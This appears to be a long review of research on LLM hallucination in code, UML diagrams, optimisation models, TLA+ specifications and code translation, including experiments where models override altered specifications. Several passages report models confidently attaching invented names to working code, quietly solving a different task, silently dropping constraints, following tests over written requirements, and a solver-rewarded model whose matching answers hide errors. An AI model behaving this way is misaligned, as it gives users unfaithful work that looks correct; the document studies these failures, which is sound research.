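A registry lookup can show only that a name exists. MiniMax-M2.7, a model in Dasu and colleagues' study, recommended the Python package `pywfm` for reading files from an oscilloscope. A package with that name exists, but it is an unrelated machine-learning tool from 2015. In 18% of the hallucinated answers about nonexistent packages and features, the model had written ordinary working code and attached the fictional name to it. These cases resemble invented meaning much more than a failed import does, and a count of missing names leaves them out.

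### What has changed since 2024

In a systematic review from November 2025, Gao and colleagues counted 5 papers on code hallucination from 2023, 20 from 2024 and 13 from the first months of 2025. They merged the earlier classification schemes into three groups: factuality (knowledge of libraries and languages), faithfulness (agreement with the task) and compatibility (fit with the environment in which the code runs). This gives researchers a shared vocabulary, but they concede that hallucinations are still hard to tell from ordinary errors.

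Labelling has become more detailed. For *CoHalLo* (2025), pairs of annotators marked the exact lines at fault, and a third person checked disagreements. They reviewed 15,000 answers from six models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, to 500 problems. They found hallucinations in 6,683 answers (45%) and sorted them into 7 broad and 13 fine types. Line labels suit additions and wrong values, but not omissions. *Better Understanding, Better Fixes?* (September 2026) extends hand labelling from code generation to automated repair.

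Researchers have also begun to use models to classify answers. Dasu and colleagues used Claude Opus 4.6 to judge 6,137 answers and compared its labels with human labels on 138 of them. The labels agreed 94% of the time on whether an answer was a hallucination, a refusal or correct. When both labeled an answer a hallucination, they agreed only 67% of the time on how the answering model had behaved, for example whether it had confidently invented something or quietly solved a different task. The judge was helped by a note in every request explaining the trap, which an ordinary specification would not include.

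Plain conflicts with the task seem to be declining faster than invented names. In Liu and colleagues' study, the newest and strongest model, DeepSeek-R1 from 2025, had the fewest hallucinations. Contradicting the task was the most frequent fault for the other four models but only the third most frequent for DeepSeek-R1, whose mistakes mostly concerned libraries and project code. Dasu and colleagues found a similar pattern when comparing models by size. On theoretically impossible requests, such as two constraints that contradict each other, models with up to 7 billion parameters hallucinated 84% of the time and models with at least 80 billion 32% of the time. On plausible but nonexistent packages and features, the rate fell only from 88% to 61%. It is unknown whether silent assumptions have become rarer, because none of these schemes counts them separately.

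### How much depends on the reader and the tasks

Annotators can't label a fault without deciding what the program should have done. In one example from Zhang and colleagues, a model reads a settings file with a function that can expose the system to attack, while the reference program uses a safer one. They classify this as a violated requirement. Most programmers would agree, but the task never mentions security, so the requirement came from the annotators and the reference program.

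Reference programs also contain unstated assumptions. The task behind the `timedelta` example asks for a function that turns phrases like "3 weeks" into lengths of time. The reference program treats a month as 30 days and a year as 365, though the task description specifies neither. A generated program that used 31 days for a month would make the same kind of assumption, but only the generated program would look wrong.

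Gao and colleagues' review has a starker case, in which the example of a "logic flow violation" is a fragment that returns x if x is greater than zero and minus x otherwise. This correctly computes an absolute value. The code would be wrong only if the request, which the example omits, called for something else.

Judgements about causes vary even more. Liu and colleagues blamed an ambiguous or incomplete task in 1.9% of cases and the model in 81%. Chen and colleagues blamed misleading wording in the task for 56% of mistakes. Much of the gap comes from method. Liu and colleagues excluded most faults that don't contradict something explicit, and their annotators blamed the model whenever the prompt had no obvious flaw. Chen and colleagues rewrote the task and accepted their explanation if the next program passed every test. That is better evidence than an annotator's impression, but the rewrite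 can add information. "The same set of unique characters" is not a neutral paraphrase of "the same characters", because it reveals which reading the tests require. The successful retry shows that the model lacked information, but not that a careful reader would have understood the original wording differently.

The choice of tasks affects the shares just as strongly. Missing modules were rare in Tian and colleagues' results, with rates of about 2% or less for 14 of the 17 models, probably because contest-style exercises seldom need outside libraries. Of the 1,212 hallucinations that Liu and colleagues found, 1,039 came from CoderEval, whose functions depend on other code in their projects. The prompts contained only a description of each function, so many undefined names were guesses about code that the prompts left out. When Liu and colleagues gave the smallest DeepSeek-Coder model relevant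 extracts from the project, the proportion of hallucinated programs in a sample of 144 fell from 43% to 20%.

Chen and colleagues' method also misses every assumption that happens to match the benchmark. They read only programs that failed, so their sample excluded programs in which the model guessed the expected meaning of "same characters," even though that guess was equally unstated.

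## Invented meaning in diagrams, mathematical models and written specifications

Language models also translate specifications into documents, such as a diagram for a team to build from or a set of equations for a solver. Invented meaning is harder to notice in these documents than in a program, because they often can't be run. It also spreads into code when a programmer faithfully implements a wrong diagram.

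### Class diagrams

A class diagram in the Unified Modeling Language (UML) shows the kinds of thing a system deals with, called classes, and their attributes and relations. A diagram for the refund shop might join a "Customer" class to an "Order" class with a line marked "1" at the customer end and "*" at the order end, which means one customer can have many orders. These marks are called multiplicities.

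In *Tracing Hallucinations in LLM Reasoning for UML Class Diagram Generation*, Rahmanian, Khomh and colleagues (2026) gave 20 modelling exercises to DeepSeek-R1, three times each at different levels of randomness. The model writes out its reasoning before it answers, and it answered in PlantUML, a text notation that software turns into a diagram. The task therefore involves two translations, from requirements to reasoning and from reasoning to diagram code. The study defines subtypes of error for each translation and for the reasoning itself.

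| Where the error occurs | Subtype | Meaning | Example | Share of errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Requirements to reasoning | Unsupported entity | A class with no basis in the text | A supplier in a film shop's ordering system | 10.4% together with missed requirements |
| | Unsupported relation | A relation, direction or multiplicity with no basis in the text | A project that owns its requirements, where the text says it uses them | 5.5% |
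| | Over-specific detail | Invented attributes, data types or multiplicities | A patient's date of birth, where the text says "new patient information" | 15.0% |
| | Missed requirement | A required element that never appears in the reasoning | No class for columns in a table of rows and columns | 10.4% together with unsupported entities |
| Reasoning to code | Dropped step | A planned element missing from the code | An account number | 14.2% together with structural mismatches |
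| | Fabricated code | An element in the code that the reasoning never planned | A link between a factory and its machines | 14.0% |
| | Contradiction | Code that conflicts with the plan on multiplicity, direction or type | "Many to one" becomes "one to one" | 20.0% |
| | Structural mismatch | Code that uses a different construct from the plan | A planned class for stock becomes attributes of the film | 14.2% together with dropped steps |
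| Within the reasoning | Speculative branch | A "maybe" that adds something without evidence | Repeated changes of mind about a factory class | 4.5% |
| | Goal drift | A decision made for looks or simplicity | Styling the diagram | 3.3% |
| | Tool misuse | A UML or PlantUML construct with the wrong meaning or syntax | The symbol for a looser kind of grouping than the one intended | 13.1% |

The annotators recorded about 420 errors in the 60 runs, or seven per diagram. Of these, 48% arose between reasoning and code, 31% between requirements and reasoning, and 21% within the reasoning. Two people independently annotated 40 of the runs. Their agreement was 94% for the step from reasoning to code, 80% for the step from requirements to reasoning, and 62% for the reasoning itself. Agreement was measured as twice the number of shared findings divided by the combined length of both lists.

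This ordering makes sense, because comparing a written plan with code takes less judgement than deciding what a text supports. For example, the film shop's description includes the sentence "When a movie is not available it is ordered", and a reader could fairly argue that this implies a supplier.

The largest group of errors has the least to do with hallucinated semantics, because it consists of departures from the model's own plan, not from the specification. The "fabricated" link between the factory and its machines may even belong in the diagram, because in what seems to be the same exercise, DeepSeek-R1 quotes the text as saying that "a factory has several machines". Conversely, if a model plans an invented supplier and then draws it, the code is faithful to the reasoning. Errors within the reasoning may never reach the diagram, since the annotators recorded speculative branches that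 the model later abandoned. Only the first four subtypes are based on a comparison with the requirements, and they cover both residue and omissions.

On the same 20 exercises, the newer DeepSeek-V4-Pro made about 104 errors, or five per diagram. Only six arose when the model turned its reasoning into code, and all six were reversed multiplicities. But departures from the requirements rose from about 2.2 per diagram with DeepSeek-R1 to about 3. The newer model followed its own plan almost perfectly but was no better at keeping that plan to what the text supports. This evidence is weak because the DeepSeek-V4-Pro figures come from 20 runs at the highest level of randomness, while the DeepSeek-R1 figure averages three levels.

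Rahmanian and colleagues also had Claude 3.7 Sonnet annotate 120 further runs of DeepSeek-R1, with GPT-4o checking its findings. The three groups ranked in the same order. In the original 60 runs, the length of the reasoning had no clear relation to the number of errors, but exercises with a higher "complexity" score tended to have fewer errors (a rank correlation of −0.33). That score adds up sentences and words, so it mostly measures the length of the exercise description. A longer description may leave the model less to invent, though the study did not test this.

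### Optimisation models that solve a different problem

An optimisation model describes a decision mathematically, with variables for the choices, constraints that limit them, and an objective to maximise or minimise. A program called a solver then finds the best permitted choice. Unlike a class diagram, the model produces an answer to compare with a known one, but an incorrect model can also produce the right answer.

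Suppose a company must open exactly two of three shops, which it expects to earn 50, 30 and 20 (in thousands a year). Let x₁ be 1 if the company opens the first shop and 0 if it doesn't, and likewise for x₂ and x₃. The correct model is

maximise 50x₁ + 30x₂ + 20x₃, subject to x₁ + x₂ + x₃ = 2.

Suppose a language model writes "≤ 2" instead of "= 2", which turns "exactly two" into "at most two". The solver chooses the first two shops under either constraint and reports 80, so a check against the known answer passes. The next year, the company expects the second shop to lose 10 and the third to lose 20. With "= 2", the solver still chooses the first two shops, for a total of 40, but with "≤ 2" it chooses only the first and reports 50. The solver has worked properly and the total looks better, but it is the most the company could earn from at most two shops, when the specification required exactly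 two.

The example of weakening "exactly two" comes from *OptArgus*, in which Li, Guo and colleagues (2026) studied how often a matching answer hides an error of this kind. They count a model as correct only if the mathematics is faithful to the problem description and the solver code is faithful to the mathematics. Rewriting the mathematics in an equivalent form does not count as an error. Their scheme has 83 types of error in four families: 18 for objectives, 18 for variables, 31 for constraints and 16 for the solver code.

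Specialists in operations research, the field that builds such models, reviewed 6,292 outputs from 13 language models on 484 problems. Some of the results were:

| Language model | Answers that match the reference | Fully correct | Matching answers that hide an error |
|---|---|---|---|
| MiniMax-M2.5 | 80.2% | 79.3% | 1.0% |
| Kimi-K2.5 | 88.6% | 85.1% | 4.0% |
| DeepSeek-v3.2 | 85.5% | 81.2% | 5.1% |
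| SIRL-Qwen2.5-7B | 90.3% | 71.9% | 20.4% |
| ORLM-LLaMA-3-8B | 73.1% | 50.4% | 31.1% |

The 13 models together gave 4,788 answers that matched the reference, and 580 of these (12%) had a hidden error. SIRL, a small model trained for this task with feedback from solvers, matched the reference most often, but a fifth of its matching answers were wrong in this way. This may be partly because a reward for the right number would not discourage such errors.

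Errors in variables were the most common, with 1,126 cases, while wrong objectives were rare, with 92. Variable errors include allowing fractional values for a quantity that only makes sense in whole units. Someone writing a problem description may not mention that half a truck is useless, relying on the kind of domain knowledge that Jackson and Zave wanted developers to write down.

These rates don't describe the strongest models. Li and colleagues left out GPT-5.4 and Gemini-3.1-Pro because the 484 problems were so easy for these models that they made too few errors to study. The researchers say such models can still fail on harder problems, which specialists also find much harder to check.

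### Form and meaning in a formal specification

TLA+ is a language for describing a system's behaviour as a set of permitted starting states and permitted steps from one state to the next. Companies such as Amazon use it to find design faults before writing the program. In *Can LLMs Write Correct TLA+ Specifications?*, Bisharat, Ortiz and colleagues (2026) asked language models to write TLA+ from English descriptions and ran two checks on the results.

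The parser SANY checks whether the text obeys the rules of the language. The model checker TLC explores every state that a small version of the system can reach and looks for violations of stated properties.

Across 25 open-weight models, the highest parser pass rate for any prompting method was 26.6%. Only one method, which gave the models instructions on one part of a specification at a time, produced any outputs that passed the model checker. Of its 650 outputs, 162 passed the parser and 56 (8.6%) passed both checks. Five proprietary models received a simpler prompt with three examples. Of these, GPT-5 passed the parser on all 26 tasks and the model checker on seven.

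Bisharat and colleagues describe five kinds of "hallucination": mathematical symbols where TLA+ expects ASCII ones, punctuation from other programming languages, leaked reasoning, output of the wrong length, and missing headers or end markers. Nearly all of these are errors of form, and a parser catches most of them. None involves a system that behaves differently from the one in the description. Leaving out a fairness condition, which requires that a step that remains possible eventually happens, would be an error of meaning. The specification would still parse, but the system it describes could wait forever.

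Much of the gap between the two pass rates has causes other than lost meaning. Under the other three methods, none of the 1,950 outputs from open-weight models passed the model checker, which the study attributes to missing modules and clashing directories in the test setup. Under the successful method, 110 of the 122 recorded failures concerned the configuration file, which sets what TLC checks and how large a version of the system it explores.

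Passing TLC is also weak evidence that a specification means what was intended. For example, the traffic light must never show green in both directions. A specification in which both lights start red and stay red satisfies that property, so TLC would accept it even though no car could ever move. To rule this out, someone has to add the requirement that each direction eventually gets a green light. The study therefore gives a good picture of errors of form in models from 2025 but little evidence of how often they invented meaning.

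### Errors carried through an intermediate description

When a translation goes through an intermediate text, the second step can be faithful to a mistake made in the first. Saha, Rabbi and colleagues (2024), in *Specification-Driven Code Translation Powered by Large Language Models*, had models describe a program in pseudocode, a mixture of English and simplified code, and then write the program in another language from that description. One of the Python programs contained this line:

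`a, b, c = b, c, a + b + c`

Python works out all three values on the right before it changes any variable. If a, b and c are 1, 2 and 4, they become 2, 4 and 7. The model described the line as four separate steps:

| Step in the description | temp | a | b | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | | 1 | 2 | 4 |
| Set temp to a | 1 | 1 | 2 | 4 |
| Set a to b | 1 | 2 | 2 | 4 |
| Set b to c | 1 | 2 | 4 | 4 |
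| Set c to temp + b + c | 1 | 2 | 4 | 9 |

The last step needs the old value of b, which was 2, but b is already 4. The description omits that the assignments happen at once. The model then translated the four steps into Java exactly, so the Java program also gives 9. A reviewer who compares the Java with the description will find nothing wrong. When the model translated the Python directly, it wrote temp + a + b in the last step, which gives 7.

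Saha and colleagues checked 250 descriptions by hand and found that 32 (13%) were wrong. All 32 led to wrong programs when the model had only the description. When the model also had the original code, which was correct, it translated 15 of the 32 correctly but still got the other 17 wrong.

Describing a program can also help a model translate it. One program adds the digits of a number and treats the first digit of a negative number as negative, so −512 gives −5 + 1 + 2 = −2. GPT-4's direct translation added −5 and 12 to get 7, while its description spelled out the steps and led to a correct program. On average, however, relying on descriptions alone lowered accuracy from 82% to 75% for GPT-4 and from 97% to 95% for DeepSeek-Coder.

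Chen, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Can Emulating Semantic Translation Help LLMs with Code Translation?*, examined why descriptions fail. They tested five models, including GPT-4o-mini and Qwen2.5-Coder, on 9,690 translations between six programming languages. Two of the researchers analysed 100 cases in which direct translation worked but translation through pseudocode didn't. The pseudocode was wrong in 66% of these cases, lacked necessary information in 27% and was ambiguous in 17%. Some cases had more than one problem.

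In one case, Qwen2.5-Coder wrote incorrect pseudocode for a program that adds the next number to a running total if that number is no larger than the total, and otherwise replaces the total with it. The pseudocode instead takes the larger of the total and the total plus the next number. With a total of 3 and a next number of 5, the program gives 5 and the pseudocode gives 8.

The information missing from the descriptions was often about data types, which determine how precisely a program calculates. When a description omits something the original program specified, the model has to fill the gap in the second step with an unstated assumption.

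Ambiguity has a similar effect. Qwen2.5-Coder described a loop as running "from 0 to length of nums", where the original stopped just before the length. Its Go translation included the length, so for a list with positions 0, 1 and 2, the loop would also try position 3. In another case, the Java expression a + (k − 1) / a − 1 became "a + integer division of (k - 1) by a - 1". If a is 3 and k is 9, the original gives 4, because Java rounds 8 / 3 down to 2. The model read the description as dividing by a − 1, which gives 7. Chen, Xu and colleagues report that adding the original program to the prompt did not resolve such ambiguities.

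### Checks that replace running the output

A tester can run the refund program on a chosen order and compare the result with the rule. The nearest equivalent for an optimisation model is to change the data and solve the model again, as in the shop example, where two shops were made unprofitable. The specialists who prepared the 484 reference models for *OptArgus* made small changes like this and also read the description, mathematics and code side by side. But this check still needs an oracle to determine whether the new answer is correct.

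Another substitute is to have a language model review the document. OptArgus does this with a coordinating agent that sends each optimisation model to specialist agents for objectives, variables, constraints and code. Li and colleagues compared it with a single reviewer built on the same language model, DeepSeek-V3.2. OptArgus raised a false alarm on 15% of the 484 correct models, and the single reviewer on 52%. On 1,266 models with one deliberate error each, OptArgus identified the right family of error in its first finding 77% of the time, but the exact type only 40% of the time. This is accurate enough to direct a human specialist's attention, but not to replace the specialist's review.

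Class diagrams have no solver to test them, so they have to be checked against the requirements text. Rahmanian and colleagues' annotators checked whether a passage in the requirements justified each element of the model's plan. The researchers then added similar instructions to the prompt, telling the model to support every class with a quotation, give multiplicities only where the text did, and reread the requirements before finishing. On 13 new cases with three Qwen3 models, this raised the average score against expert diagrams by 4.0 percentage points over a one-sentence prompt. The score combines how much of the expert diagram the model reproduced with how much of its own diagram was right, so the improvement may come partly from fewer omissions. The study compared the prompt only with a minimal one, so a detailed prompt of another kind might also have helped.

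In the same study, DeepSeek-R1 often quoted a sentence from the requirements and then made a decision that the sentence didn't support. In one exercise, it quoted a line about things that a project creates and uses, and concluded that those things could not exist without the project. Even when a model is required to give quotations, a reviewer therefore has to check that each one supports its element.

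Rahmanian and colleagues also tried a second pass, in which the model compared its finished diagram code with its reasoning. Scores fell by about one point for two of the models and rose by about one for the third. This may partly be because bringing the code into line with the reasoning preserves anything invented there, such as a supplier.

A description of code can be tested with a round trip, in which a model regenerates the original program from the description alone and the tester runs the result. Chen, Xu and colleagues used this method to compare DeepSeek-R1's descriptions with those of the five models they were testing. DeepSeek-R1's descriptions did better on the round trip and also raised the success rate of translation into other languages by 8% on easy problems and 22% on hard ones. A round trip can still miss an ambiguity if the model interprets its own wording correctly. For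 example, a description containing "from 0 to length" could pass in the original language but fail in Go.

A parser and a model checker can check a formal specification, but neither compares it with the English it came from. That comparison is a separate problem for tests and proofs.

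## Experiments that alter a familiar specification

To find out whether the 30 days in the refund program come from training, a researcher can change the rule to an unusual period, say 23 days, and ask a model for many programs. If most of them allow 23 days, the model is following the text. If most allow 30, the familiar version is probably overriding it. If the periods scatter over 22, 24 and 32, the model is making mistakes that don't point to any familiar rule. The researcher should also test a 30-day rule, because if the model gets that wrong too, little can be learned from its failure at 23.

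A model can retain a function's behaviour from training without retaining its wording. In an example from *Detecting Functional Memorization in Code Language Models* (2026), the open model OLMo-3-32B wrote a C function that identifies a credit card's brand from its leading digits. The code shared almost no text with a function in the training data, but the two behaved alike on nine of ten inputs. A comparison model's function matched the training function on none. A search for copied text would therefore miss this kind of memorization.

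### An altered signature format

Kozyreva and Hoque (2026), in *Evaluating the Effectiveness of LLMs in Aiding Compliance Testing of PKCS#1-v1.5*, altered a widely used format for digital signatures. To sign a message, software computes a short fingerprint of it, called a hash, and surrounds the hash with padding before applying the secret key. The padded version has a fixed layout:

`00 01 | FF FF ... FF | 00 | T`

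T contains the hash and identifies the method that produced it. The format requires at least eight FF bytes, and the full encoding must be as long as the key, or 256 bytes for a common 2048-bit key. Software that checks signatures should reject any departure from this layout, because a lax check can let an attacker forge a signature. To test such software, researchers need messages that are malformed in known ways.

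Kozyreva and Hoque wrote the format as a formal grammar with 20 rules for the layout and 8 constraints, such as the minimum amount of padding. They then altered the grammar automatically with 13 operators:

| Part altered | What the operators do |
|---|---|
| Layout and values (9 operators) | Delete a component, overwrite one value with another, repeat a value, exchange two values, exchange two components, move bytes between fields, add a stray byte at the end, or mark a tag or a length as being in a longer form |
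| A value together with its length field (1) | Add or remove one byte and adjust the length field to match |
| Constraints (3) | Delete a constraint, reverse its comparisons (≥ becomes <), or exchange parts of two constraints |

This gave them 1,500 different grammars, some with several alterations. For each one, GPT-5-nano, a small OpenAI model from 2025, had to write a Python script that generates messages in the altered format. Of the scripts, 1,442 ran at the first attempt and 55 more after the model saw the error message, a success rate of 99.8%. Only 262 (17.5%) implemented the altered grammar faithfully. Kozyreva and Hoque sorted the others into five types of error, apart from three cases in which the model never produced a working script:

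| Outcome | Scripts | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Faithful | 262 | 17.5% |
| Follows the alteration but gets the padding length wrong | 402 | 26.8% |
| Ignores the alteration completely | 17 | 1.1% |
| Ignores part of it, and the grammar contradicts itself | 440 | 29.3% |
| Ignores part of it for no apparent reason | 270 | 18.0% |
| Produces random strings unrelated to the grammar | 106 | 7.1% |
| No working script | 3 | 0.2% |

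With the SHA-256 hash, T takes up 51 bytes, so a 256-byte message needs 256 − 3 − 51 = 202 bytes of padding. If the altered grammar adds a byte at the end but keeps the total at 256, the padding must shrink to 201 bytes, and a script that hard-codes 202 will produce messages one byte too long.

Someone who only ran the scripts would hardly notice these problems. For each type of error, at least 98.9% of the faulty scripts produced messages of varying length, so they seemed to be working. The messages were even useful for testing 48 cryptographic libraries, where Kozyreva and Hoque used them to reproduce 10 of 13 known kinds of fault, including all five that could allow forged signatures. They also found a new one in the LibTomCrypt library, which accepted a message without its leading zero byte. They blame unfaithful scripts for the three known kinds they missed.

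### What the 82.5% includes

Kozyreva and Hoque report hallucination in 1,238 of the 1,500 scripts (82.5%). That total counts every script that was not faithful, including three that the model did not produce, and much of it has little to do with invented meaning.

The largest group, the 440 scripts for contradictory grammars, had no faithful translation. For example, if an operator reverses the padding constraint, the grammar requires fewer than 8 bytes of padding while the total length still requires about 200, and no script can satisfy both. Kozyreva and Hoque also told the model in the prompt to ignore constraints it couldn't enforce, so it was following instructions when it dropped one of the two. They accept that a person would also have to choose, and call this group an expected limitation. They object that the model dropped constraints silently, but the prompt also prohibited any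 explanation outside the code, so the model could disclose its choice only in the script's comments.

The prompt also explains some of the 106 scripts that produced random strings, because it included an instruction to add a fallback that generates "simple random strings" if anything went wrong. These scripts failed at the task, but the model didn't invent the random strings.

The 402 padding errors look more like the wrong comparison in the refund program, because the model followed the alteration but got the arithmetic wrong. Some may have a different cause. The group includes scripts with a hard-coded padding length, and if that length came from the standard format, the error is a small prior override. Kozyreva and Hoque don't count hard-coded lengths separately from incorrect formulas.

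The remaining 287 scripts (19.1%) ignored all or part of the alteration, with no contradiction to explain it. In 270 of these, the model implemented only part of the alteration, for reasons that remain unexplained. In the other 17 (1.1% of all scripts), it reverted entirely to the standard format, which is the clearest form a prior override would take.

Even the 17 need careful interpretation. The model completely ignored the alterations in about 8 of 99 cases when they affected only constraints, compared with 6 of 796 when they affected only the layout and values. Kozyreva and Hoque suggest that a grammar with an intact layout looks so much like the standard that the model recognises it and relies on what it learned about the standard. This is plausible, but eight cases are few, and there is another possible explanation. Deleting a constraint only widens what the grammar permits, so standard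 messages still satisfy it. A script that generates only standard messages misses the point of the test but doesn't contradict its specification. The prompt also asked for "valid outputs when possible", which could be read as valid by the usual standard.

GPT-5-nano was still unreliable, with only about a quarter of its work faithful even after excluding the contradictory grammars and missing scripts. It is hard to tell how much of the failure the alterations caused, because the experiment altered all 1,500 grammars and had no control. Padding errors occurred in 24% to 35% of scripts for every category of alteration, so the model might often have failed on the original format too. The study also covers only one small model and one format, and its authors acknowledge that distinguishing a contradictory grammar from an unexplained deviation was sometimes a matter of judgement.

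### Plus means minus

Thimmaiah, Zhang and colleagues (ICML, 2026) included the missing control in *LLMs Lean on Priors, Not Programming Language Semantics*. Their benchmark, PLSemanticsBench, gives a model a program in a small C-like language and formal rules that define what every symbol does. The model acts as an interpreter and predicts the final value of each variable. The experiment therefore tests whether the model applies a specification, but not whether it can translate one into code.

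Each program comes in three versions. In the ordinary version, symbols have their usual meanings. In the swapped version, the rules exchange the meanings of + and −, × and ÷, "and" and "or", "less than" and "greater than", and "equal" and "not equal". In the third version, unfamiliar letters from an old script of the Caucasus replace the operators and keywords such as `while`, and the rules define what each letter does.

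Here is a three-line program of this sort, without its variable declarations:

| Line | Usual meanings | + and − swapped |
|---|---|---|
| `a = 10` | a is 10 | a is 10 |
| `b = a + 3` | b is 13 | b is 7 |
| `c = b - 5` | c is 8 | c is 12 |

For the swapped version, a model that follows the rules it was given will answer 10, 7 and 12, while one that uses the usual meanings will answer 10, 13 and 8. With new symbols, the second line might read `b = a ★ 3`, with a rule that ★ means addition. The correct answer is then 10, 13 and 8 again, but the model can't get it without using the rules.

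Thimmaiah and colleagues tested 11 models from 2024 and 2025. Their abstract mentions accuracy of up to 90% under ordinary rules and falls of as much as 40 to 60 points, but some of the individual results are more extreme. These are the percentages of correct predictions on 162 short programs, which the researchers had adapted by hand from coding exercises:

| Model | Ordinary | Swapped | New symbols |
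|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini, told to reason step by step | 65 | 3 | 27 |
| Llama-3.3 70B, told to reason step by step | 77 | 2 | 48 |
| DeepSeek-Qwen 32B | 95 | 3 | 77 |
| QwQ 32B | 98 | 7 | 86 |
| o3-mini | 100 | 63 | 95 |
| GPT-5-mini | 100 | 79 | 99 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 99 | 98 | 100 |

### Testing the prior override explanation

Prior override predicts that swapped symbols will cause more trouble than new ones, because a plus sign, unlike an unknown letter, already has a meaning that competes with the rule. If the model simply found unusual rules hard to apply, new symbols should cause at least as much trouble as swapped ones. Both versions require the model to look up what a symbol does, and the new symbols also replace keywords, which the swap leaves unchanged. The results for DeepSeek-Qwen 32B (3% with swapped symbols, 77% with new ones) are very hard to explain without some competition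 between the familiar meaning and the rule.

Thimmaiah and colleagues also ruled out two simpler explanations. Most of the models could read the formal notation, since they almost always matched rules with the right English descriptions when choosing from five options, even under swapped meanings. The rare letters were not the main problem either, although models split them into several tokens, the pieces of text they process as units, which makes the prompt longer and perhaps harder. When the researchers replaced the letters with single-token symbols and tested GPT-4o-mini again, without step-by-step reasoning, its accuracy fell from 8.4% to 7.0%.

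Telling a model to reason step by step helped when the rules kept their usual meanings but not when the meanings were swapped. Llama-3.3 70B's accuracy rose from 25% to 77% with the usual meanings and fell from 5% to 2% with the swapped ones. The model may be carrying out each step carefully but with the wrong operation.

The main score only counts whether an answer is right under the supplied rules, so a fall in accuracy doesn't show that models gave the familiar answers instead. In the example, a model that answers 10, 13 and 8 has clearly used the usual meanings throughout, while one that answers 10, 7 and 2 has applied the swap on the second line but not the third. Both score zero. Results also depend on how the rules are written. The table above uses 78 very fine-grained rules. With a coarser set of 36, QwQ 32B's score under swapped meanings rose from 7% to 71%, while o3-mini's fell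 from 63% to 41%. A fixed tendency to use the usual meaning of + would not by itself produce changes that large, or in opposite directions.

Gemini 2.5 Pro avoided the problem only on short programs. On random programs generated by software, with a median length of 794 lines, its accuracy was 69% with the usual meanings, 39% with swapped ones and 47% with new symbols. The small gap between the last two suggests that length and unfamiliarity caused much of the fall, and that the familiar meanings added to it. In the hardest task, models had to list every rule applied and every intermediate value, and only four of the 11 ever got a program completely right. Gemini did best, with 32% under ordinary rules and 35% under swapped ones, so the difficulty there was keeping track of a long calculation rather than setting aside the usual meanings.

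The results fit the earlier `remove_duplicates` example, in which a familiar name seems to have had much the same effect as a familiar symbol does here. But redefining + is an extreme case. Programmers sometimes do it in languages such as C++ and Python, but it conflicts with a model's training far more than a shop's unusual refund period does. The falls in accuracy are therefore a poor guide to how often a model would replace 23 days with 30. All the models are also at least a year old, and the swap affected the newest one least.

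### A follow-up that seems to disagree

Marinov, Thimmaiah and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting Program Exit Code with LLMs and Programming Language Semantics*, used the same language and programs but gave the model a simpler task: deciding whether a program will run without an error and, if not, which rule it breaks. For every valid program, they made five faulty ones, one each with a division by zero, a remainder after division by zero, an undeclared variable, a `break` outside any loop, and a `continue` outside any loop (both commands belong inside loops). They tested only open models, from the Qwen, DeepSeek and Ministral families.

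On short programs, the median fall in accuracy was 19 points with swapped meanings and 32 with new symbols, the reverse of the earlier pattern. This reversal holds particularly for the weaker models, so it is less evidence against prior override than it first appears. Among the strongest models, DeepSeek-Qwen 32B still did worse with swapped meanings (71%) than with new symbols (88%), as did Ministral 3 14B when it reasoned step by step (78% and 89%). Qwen2.5-Coder 32B, also in this group, did better with swapped meanings (78%) than with new symbols (68%).

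The simpler question is a poor test of the swap because only division by zero, which accounts for one program in six, depends on a symbol whose meaning changes. A model that applied the usual meanings throughout could still classify about five sixths of the programs correctly (83%). A fall of 19 points is about what one would expect if models mostly kept giving the division sign its usual meaning. Consistent with this, Marinov and colleagues report that accuracy on division by zero fell under the swap. New symbols affect more of the faulty programs than the swap does, because they disguise `break` and `continue`.

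The follow-up is therefore compatible with prior override but adds little independent support for it, particularly because four of its five authors also worked on the original benchmark. It does confirm that unfamiliar symbols alone cause difficulty, especially for smaller models.

### Requirements against tests

In the experiments so far, the text of a specification conflicts with something the model learned in training. Specifications can also conflict with each other. Under a shop's written rule, day 14 might count, while one of the shop's tests requires a refusal on day 14. A program can satisfy only one, so a model that doesn't mention the conflict has silently assumed which is correct.

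In *When Specifications Conflict*, Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) built 67 conflicts of this kind from MBPP, a public set of short Python exercises. In each, a description and three visible tests disagreed on one point, such as whether a threshold is inclusive or whether counting starts at zero or one. The researchers presented each conflict four times, swapping the two behaviours between the description and the tests and using both orders for each arrangement. Swapping the behaviours cancels out any preference for the original exercise, which the models may have seen in training. The prompt didn't say whether the description or the tests should prevail, and the researchers used hidden tests to determine which one the program followed.

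The 12 models differed widely. Among programs that clearly followed one source, the share that followed the tests was 16.5% for Gemma-3-4B, 17.4% for GPT-4.1-nano, 94.0% for Kimi K3 and 97.1% for Claude Opus 4.8. It was 85.7% for GPT-5-nano, the model used in the signature study. Stronger models tended to follow the tests more often, though not in strict order of ability. One possible reason is that developers often train coding models by rewarding programs that pass tests, but the experiment doesn't examine this.

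Tests are a kind of example, and the same researchers found that in mathematics, models usually did not follow examples. They gave models two definitions of a function, in different forms, and asked for its value at a point where the two disagree. Models used a formula rather than a description in plain words 87% of the time, a formula rather than a list of examples 93% of the time, and plain words rather than examples 78% of the time. They also used a logical formula rather than a complete table of values in 88% of cases, although the table contained the answer and the formula had to be worked out. So there is no general ranking of sources that a specification writer could rely on. Adding a worked example to the refund rule might settle a doubtful point for one model and have no effect on another.

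Models had little opportunity to point out the conflict because they were asked only for code or a value. Wang and colleagues therefore repeated the mathematical experiment with two models and allowed them to answer "uncertain". DeepSeek-V4-Pro did so in only 6% of cases and GPT-5-nano in 17%. GPT-5-nano answered "uncertain" 64% of the time when a formula disagreed with a sentence containing mathematical notation, but less than 2% of the time when plain words disagreed with examples.

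### Outdated instructions against working code

Coding agents, which read and edit a project's files on their own, face the same problem in practice. Most projects that use them have an instruction file with conventions for the agent to follow, and these files often go out of date. *Stale Instruction Files Override the Code in Coding Agents* (Xu and Wu, 2026) used 40 small Python projects in which the file specified one convention and all the existing code followed another. For example, the file might specify `print` for reporting progress while the code used Python's logging tools. Each convention appeared in the file in some projects and in the code in others, so a model's bias toward one convention could not explain the result. The agents had to add a feature that involved four or five such choices.

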